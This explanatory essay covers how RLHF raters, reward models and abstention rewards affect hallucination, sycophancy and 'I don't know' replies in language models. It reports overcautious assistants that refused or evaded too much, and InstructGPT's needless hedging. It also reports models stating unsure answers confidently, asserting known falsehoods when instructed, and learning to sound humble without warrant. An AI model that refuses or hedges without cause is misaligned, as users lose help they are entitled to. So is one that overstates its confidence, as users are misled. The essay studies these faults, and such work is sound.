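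The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of a model's non-correct replies that are wrong answers instead of partial answers or admissions of ignorance. The rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that about 22% of its replies were wrong, which gives a hallucination rate of roughly 69%.

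These figures imply that Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% of questions right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly but was wrong more than four times as often. If users can check the answers, they may prefer Fable's extra correct ones. Otherwise, they may prefer a model whose answers are nearly always right.

Newer models don't necessarily abstain more. Anthropic reports in its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model abstained less than Mythos 5 on factual questions without access to outside sources. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, for a slightly lower net score. It was also more willing to assert claims it knew to be false when instructed to and the harm seemed low. In Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. A benchmark that only marks answers right or wrong would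 miss this suppressed uncertainty whenever the answer was correct.

By contrast, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is much less prone to hallucination and sycophancy than Sonnet 4.6. The two improvements might have a common cause, but they could equally have come from separate measures, since so much changes between models.

### Raters and the other causes of fabrication

Models give many wrong answers before any rater is involved. The base version of Mistral-7B got about 48% of Huang and colleagues' trivia questions wrong, and the finished version got about 58% wrong. Later training also turned uncertain errors into stable ones. When the researchers generated ten new answers to each question the finished models had confidently gotten wrong, the models repeated the same false name in 68% of cases.

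Imitation may teach a model to guess, independently of raters' preferences. If a person writes an example response giving a library's opening date, and the model hasn't learned that date, training on the response teaches the model to produce dates it has no basis for. Scoring that gives no credit for abstaining would reinforce the habit, as would raters' dislike of non-answers.

The evidence for raters' part in the two faults varies from one link to the next:

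| Link | Strength of evidence | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Raters favour responses that match the user's views | Moderate | One dataset, and a label that includes reasonable requests |
| Reward models favour agreement with false beliefs | Strong, for a minority of prompts | The responses were written to order |
| Preference training increases sycophancy | Mixed | The direction varies with the kind of sycophancy and the method |
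| Raters favour agreement because of a conversational preference | Weak | Failure to spot errors can have the same effect |
| People favour invented answers over non-answers | Moderate | Satisfaction ratings, from people who couldn't check the answers |
| Reward models favour invented answers over "I don't know" | Untested | The reward-model tests described here compared other things |
| Later training makes wrong answers more confident | Strong | Imitation contributes, and probabilities are not wording |
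| Raters' preference for answers causes fabrication | Weak | Imitation and scoring predict much the same behaviour |

Current models differ widely in how often they invent answers, which is a further reason to doubt that a shared conversational habit largely determines the rate. If raters everywhere prefer answers and training reliably passes that preference on to models, hallucination rates of 4% and 69% are hard to explain. Developers can evidently train a model to admit ignorance, whatever their raters prefer. Google hasn't said enough about how it trained Gemini 4 Argon to show whether it changed the ratings, added a penalty for wrong answers or did something else.

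## Can instructions to raters change the outcome?

A developer who wants a model to admit doubt more often could tell raters to reward it. OpenAI told its raters to reward epistemic humility when training InstructGPT. The trained model wrote a paragraph on why nobody could predict what a cannonball would do to a pumpkin, though Ouyang and colleagues point out that the pumpkin would very likely explode. They also noticed the model claiming that a simple question had no single answer when the context made one fairly clear. They suspect the instruction was partly responsible.

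If Ouyang and colleagues are right, a line in the instructions can change a model's behaviour more than its developers wanted. But they didn't train a second model on ratings collected without that line, and they chose examples to illustrate the fault instead of counting how often it occurred. Other instructions may have had the opposite effect. OpenAI told raters labelling the training data to put helpfulness above truthfulness, and reversed that order only for its final evaluations. The wording also changed during the project. Ouyang and colleagues call for more study of how different instructions affect the ratings and the model.

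### How harmlessness ratings produced evasive assistants

Anthropic's early assistants refused too much, and some versions recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The cause of the refusals seems to have been what the company asked its raters to choose. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two sets of comparisons. In the first, workers asked the model for help and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the second, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one, which training then treated as the worse reply. The researchers concluded that answering "I can't answer that" was probably enough to score very well on provocative prompts.

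*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a later paper from the same company, attributes the evasiveness to workers having rewarded it. The task was able to override any preference for answers that these workers brought to the job. But they were judging harm, not whether a model should admit ignorance. Those who picked the more harmful reply could also favor a refusal without liking it, because they only had to find the other reply more harmful.

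For the tests in the later paper, Anthropic told workers to choose a thoughtful, open reply over an evasive one if both were about equally harmless. The model trained to be both helpful and harmless then had a much smaller lead in harmlessness over the model trained only to be helpful. The first model's harmlessness score also fell late in training, and the researchers suspect it was becoming more evasive, which workers now marked down.

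The new instruction is a plausible cause, but Anthropic had also switched from Upwork and MTurk workers to workers from Surge AI. The instruction also applied only to the tests, and the human comparisons used for training came from the earlier period. The case therefore suggests that instructions can change ratings, but it can't show that training on the changed ratings would have produced a different model.

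The paper's main experiment gets closer to that, with a language model in place of the human raters. This model compared replies for harmlessness using 16 written principles, and the assistant trained on its choices was "virtually never evasive". With too much training, the assistant began adding stock reassurance, such as telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreactions, which seemed to help, though they judged this by reading samples. The assistant had also already learned from revised replies that were rarely evasive, so the principles alone don't explain its lack of evasiveness.

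### What OpenAI's published standard asks for

Developers now publish some of the standards they want models to meet. OpenAI intended its first *Model Spec* (2024), a document on how its models should behave, partly as guidance for people who label data for RLHF. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) ranks five outcomes from best to worst:

1. a right answer, given confidently
2. a right answer with a hedge
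3. no answer
4. a wrong answer with a hedge
5. a wrong answer, given confidently

This order adds non-answers to the middle of the one Fein and colleagues used for hedged and direct answers. A rater who followed it would rank "I don't know" above a wrong opening year, no matter how well the wrong answer was written.

The rule of thumb in OpenAI's Model Spec is that a model should express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. The Spec suggests "I think" when the model has a leading guess that could easily be wrong, and "I don't know" when it has no leading guess. The model should avoid percentages unless someone asks for them.

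The examples also distinguish good non-answers from bad ones. When a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for, the approved reply is to say that the label is hard to read and ask for the name of the medicine. Replying "I can't answer that" or guessing that it is ibuprofen breaks the guidelines. When a model fails to solve a hard mathematics problem, describing the failed attempts and offering to continue is only a minor fault, but replying "This question is too hard for me" is a violation.

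People in conversation are also more forgiving of a non-answer when it comes with a reason or some help. But OpenAI doesn't cite conversational norms here, and each approved reply is more useful than the rejected one.

Clarifying questions are harder to judge. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should assume they mean Rochester, New York, say so, and invite a correction. Asking which Rochester they mean is a violation. But if a user asks who is on the Giants' roster, the model may ask which team they mean, and it violates the rule if it guesses without any context. The general principle is to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, but two careful raters could easily disagree about these cases. "Which town?" is easier to judge, because a user who asks about "the town library" gives no reason to assume any particular town.

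OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report another revision in August 2026, which clarified how models should handle false premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The wording of the October 2025 ranking may therefore be out of date.

### Why a ranking isn't enough

The ranking gives an order but no distances, and the distances determine when a model should hedge. Suppose the five outcomes score 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and an answer has a chance p of being right. The average scores are

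plain answer: 4p

hedged answer: 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1

no answer: 2.

The plain answer scores highest when p is above 0.5, and giving no answer scores highest when p is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5 all three options tie, so the hedged answer never scores higher than both of the others.

Ordinary comparisons have the same problem. A rater who knows the right year and follows the ranking will choose "It opened in 1911" over the hedged version whenever 1911 is right. If such answers are right 60% of the time, raters will choose the plain version in 60% of the comparisons, and strong training could remove nearly all the hedges from answers that are wrong 40% of the time. OpenAI adds that the ranking doesn't mean the assistant should avoid expressing uncertainty, but raters who followed the ranking in either-or comparisons could teach a model to avoid it. OpenAI hasn't said that it uses the ranking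 this way.

A heavier penalty for confident errors would make hedging the best choice in some cases. Suppose a plain answer scores 4 if right and −12 if wrong, a hedged answer scores 3 if right and −3 if wrong, and no answer scores 0. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the hedged answer has the highest expected score when p is between 0.5 and 0.9. Below that range no answer scores best, and above it the plain answer does.

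| Chance of being right | Best reply with scores 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | Best reply with scores 4, 3, 0, −3, −12 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | No answer | No answer |
| 70% | Plain answer | Hedged answer |
| 95% | Plain answer | Plain answer |

These numbers are illustrative, and a medical assistant would need harsher ones than a quiz app. But raters need some way to report that one mistake is much worse than another. Anthropic's interface in 2022 let workers show how strongly they preferred a reply. Bai and colleagues used this to discard the weakest preferences, then gave all the others equal weight. If they had kept the strength ratings, they could have distinguished a mild preference for a plain right answer from a strong objection to a plain wrong one.

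### Getting raters to check the facts

To rank replies by correctness, raters also need to be able to find out what is correct. Anthropic told its workers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only replies that were both helpful and honest. The workers still often preferred replies with broken web links, which they could have detected by clicking on them. The researchers hadn't expected the workers to do much fact-checking.

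Asking raters to value truth may therefore achieve little unless checking is part of the task. A form could require them to mark each factual answer as right, wrong or unverifiable before choosing between responses. If raters caught more errors, training should also reward the model less for answering every question. The dead links show why this step might be needed, but they don't show that it would work.

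The reward model trained on these workers' choices shows what can happen without it. Bai and colleagues tested it on pairs in which they already knew the better reply, and it chose correctly in 86% of them. But in its three most confident mistakes, it preferred a polished, misleading answer to an admission of ignorance. In the worst, a user asked how American presidential elections work. One reply admitted not knowing and suggested Google. The other gave a fluent explanation but said there are 270 electors. There are 538, and a candidate needs 270 to win.

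Unlike the other tests of reward models, this one compares an inaccurate answer with "I don't know", but it has only three examples. In the worst example, people wrote both replies, whereas the reward model had been trained only on text written by models. "I don't know" is also a poor reply to such a well-documented question, so a low score for it is at least partly justified.

### Scoring raters and auditing their choices

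Developers can mix pairs whose right choice they already know into the raters' work, and use the results to select or retrain raters. OpenAI tested applicants partly on how often they agreed with its researchers' rankings, with a flexible cutoff of 75%. Anthropic chose its regular workers mainly for the quality of their writing, and later found that they agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

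An overall agreement rate could hide a rater's tendency to reject justified "I don't know" replies. If such a reply is the better one in only one test pair in 20, a rater could get every one of those pairs wrong and still score 95%. The test would need plenty of these pairs and a separate score for them. It would also need pairs in which "I don't know" is unjustified, or raters could pass by always choosing it.

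Answer keys contain mistakes too. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, a person working from labels suggested by ChatGPT checked 62 answers that automatic matching had marked wrong, and judged 40 of them to be right. The sample was chosen to cover different kinds of cases, so this isn't a general error rate. But raters scored against such a key could learn to reject correct answers in unexpected wording.

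Checking whether raters agree doesn't solve this. Sadi and colleagues found that both of their raters had marked the same clarifying questions as incorrect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stressful working conditions might push many raters' choices in the same direction, in which case collecting more ratings would not cancel the bias. They propose an audit but have no results yet. Although they are concerned with stress rather than conversational norms, the same reasoning applies to any habit that raters share.

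Adding raters can make a wrong verdict more likely. If each rater has a 60% chance of choosing an invented year over an honest "I don't know", a majority of three raters will choose the invented year about 65% of the time, and a majority of 11 about 75% of the time. A useful audit would instead take pairs in which a non-answer lost, check whether the winning answer was right, and report how often honest non-answers lost to false answers.

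### Judging a question by what follows it

Clarifying questions need a different change, because even a rater who has every fact can't see what a question will lead to. Extending the comparison by one exchange, as Zhang, Knox and Choi did, would let the rater see that.

In the library example, a rater would see "Which town?", the user's reply and the model's next message. If that message gives the right year, the question was worth asking. If the model instead says it has no information about any town's library, the question wasted the user's time and an immediate "I don't know" would have been better. Labels collected this way should teach a model to ask only when it can use the reply.

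Extending prompts into longer conversations would cost more, since somebody has to play the user and the rater has more to read. A developer could limit the cost by extending only the ambiguous prompts. In the InstructGPT project, raters marked about 8% of the training prompts used for comparisons as ambiguous.

### A sample rubric

A rubric for factual questions that combines these changes could fit on a card:

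1. Look up the facts before judging the style. Mark each answer right, wrong or unverifiable.
2. Check what the model had to go on, including earlier messages and any search results. Treat a guess with no basis as wrong, even if it might be right by luck.
3. Use the five-step ranking, and record a confident error as much worse than a hedged one.
4. Among non-answers, prefer one with a true reason or a useful next step. Give no credit for a false reason.
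5. Read the next exchange before judging a question back.
6. Don't reward a hedge or a strengthener that tells the user nothing.

The six library replies could appear in two situations. In the first, the user has already named the town and the model has found a reliable record that gives the date as 1911. In the second, nobody has named the town, so 1911 is a guess, but the model could search for the date once the user specified the library.

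| Reply | Town known, record found | Town unknown, no record |
|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 1911." | 1st | 5th: a guess presented as fact |
| "I'm certain it opened in 1911." | 2nd: the certainty adds nothing | 6th: a guess presented as certain |
| "I think it opened in 1911, but I'm not sure." | 3rd: right, but needlessly doubtful | 4th: a guess, with a warning |
| "I don't know. I have no information about that library." | 6th: the reason is false | 2nd: true, but doesn't ask for the missing detail |
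| "Which town?" | 4th: the user has already said | 1st, if the model then finds the date |
| "I can't help with that question." | 5th: no reason or next step | 3rd: unhelpful, but invents nothing |

The three answers rank above all three non-answers in the first situation and below all of them in the second, so a general instruction to favour answers, or to favour humility, would be wrong in one of the two.

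### How raters and models could get round the rules

The rubric's second step is the hardest, because raters often can't tell whether a model has good information or is guessing. "It opened in 1911" looks the same either way. If the model used a search engine, the developer can show raters the results. If it answered from memory, the developer could ask the same question ten times and tell raters how often it gave the same year. That would expose many guesses, but not the stable errors that Huang and colleagues found.

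If a straight answer would reveal dangerous or explicitly confidential information, the October 2025 Model Spec tells the model to answer as though it didn't have that information. An "I don't know" given for this reason isn't meant to report what the model knows, so a rater who rewarded it for honesty would be making a mistake.

A model could also learn to sound humble without learning when humility is warranted. Once raters reward reasons, it can attach "I have no information about that" to any question. InstructGPT's excessive hedging may be an example of this. Ouyang and colleagues think that adversarial data collection, in which people look for prompts that trigger a fault, could greatly reduce the hedging. For the library question, that would mean including many pairs in which the model has a reliable record and raters should prefer the plain answer.

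OpenAI's Model Spec includes a case of this kind, in which a user asks for the MD5 hash of "hello". The hash is a fixed string that appears in many programming tutorials, so the model should know it, and giving the right string after "If I remember correctly" is a minor fault. If the user asks for the hash of "gremlin", which the model is unlikely to have memorised, it should say that it isn't sure and recommend a tool that computes hashes.

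Raters may also misapply or ignore written rules, as Anthropic's workers seem to have done with the dead links. Some rules even encourage the habit they are supposed to control. OpenAI told raters in its final InstructGPT evaluations to put truthfulness first, but to settle borderline cases by asking which output they would rather get from "a customer assistant who is trying to help you". To answer that, raters have to judge the model as they would a person they were talking to, and most people expect a customer assistant to have an answer.

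Even when raters follow a rule, the trained model may not follow it, because the reward model can learn something cruder from the raters' choices. A developer might then have to correct the reward model as well, as Fein and colleagues did. OpenAI calls its Model Spec a "north star" and has released tests that measure how well its models follow it.

### Rewarding "I don't know" directly

For questions with known answers, developers can use a program instead of raters to reward abstention. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. The reward for "I don't know", r, varied from −0.5 to 0.3.

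An answer with a chance p of being right gets an average reward of 2p − 1, which is more than the reward r for abstaining only when p is above (1 + r)/2. The table gives this threshold and the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions after training.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Granite 2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen 4B: right / wrong / abstained |
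|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

At −0.5, neither model abstained. The questions had four possible answers, so even a blind guess scored as well on average as "I don't know".

Granite stopped answering altogether when the reward for not answering was 0.3 points. Before training it got about 47% of the questions right, so answering everything would have lost it 0.06 points per question. To earn more than 0.3, it would have had to identify questions that it got right more than 65% of the time. Qwen started at 67.5%, so answering everything earned it 0.35 points per question, slightly more than not answering. This probably explains why the same reward made Granite stop answering but only made Qwen more selective. A developer would have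 to adjust the reward for each model, and perhaps for each subject.

After training, Qwen was more cautious. Compared with the untrained model given the option to abstain, it gave wrong answers 17.0 percentage points less often, but also right answers 17.4 points less often. This is an improvement if a wrong answer does somewhat more harm than a right one does good. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

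The method failed on open-ended mathematics problems. Granite almost never produced "I don't know" before training, and at a reward of −0.25 it never did so afterwards. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only replies that a model already produces sometimes.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* shows how raising the penalty for wrong answers can have no effect on training. A right answer received a reward of 1 − τ, a wrong one −τ and an abstention 0, where τ is the confidence threshold. Training compared each reply's reward with the average for other replies to the same question. If none of the replies abstained, a higher τ lowered every reward equally, so the comparison didn't change.

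Preference ratings have a similar weakness, since raters can't choose an honest "I don't know" if none of the responses contains one. New instructions would therefore work only if developers also included good non-answers in the comparisons.

Jha and colleagues avoided the problem by replacing a random 30% of a set of answers with "I don't know" and training Granite to imitate the set before reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, Granite got 26% of the mathematics problems wrong, down from 54%, and 35% right, down from 46%. Using "I don't know" only for questions the model had got wrong did worse, although they had expected it to do better. They think this version of the training data included too many abstentions. The model trained on it abstained in about 60% of its replies before reinforcement learning began.

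Results with a larger model, Qwen3-14B, are mixed. With only a prompt that stated the threshold, it answered 79% of trivia questions and got 43% of those answers wrong. Four versions trained with penalties for errors answered 28% to 46% of the questions and got 22% to 31% of those answers wrong. Only one of the four scored better on average than it would have by never answering, and the results weren't enough to tell which version of the training was best.

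Training a separate selector worked better. The researchers left the original model unchanged, trained the selector to estimate whether each answer was right, and showed only the answers that passed a threshold. This system answered 31% of the trivia questions, and 14.5% of its answers were wrong. With a simpler filter based on the model's own confidence, the system answered 20% of the questions, and 23% of those answers were wrong. On a second set of questions, however, 43% of the answers that passed the selector were wrong, and never answering would have scored better.

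Training with direct rewards can make a model abstain, as Mohamadi and colleagues also found in 2025. Getting it to abstain on the right questions is harder. A program with an answer key can check an answer such as "1911", but it can't easily judge whether "I have no information about that library" is true, or whether the model needed to ask "Which town?" Developers who want models to give good reasons and ask useful questions will probably still need raters, or models that apply a written rubric instead.
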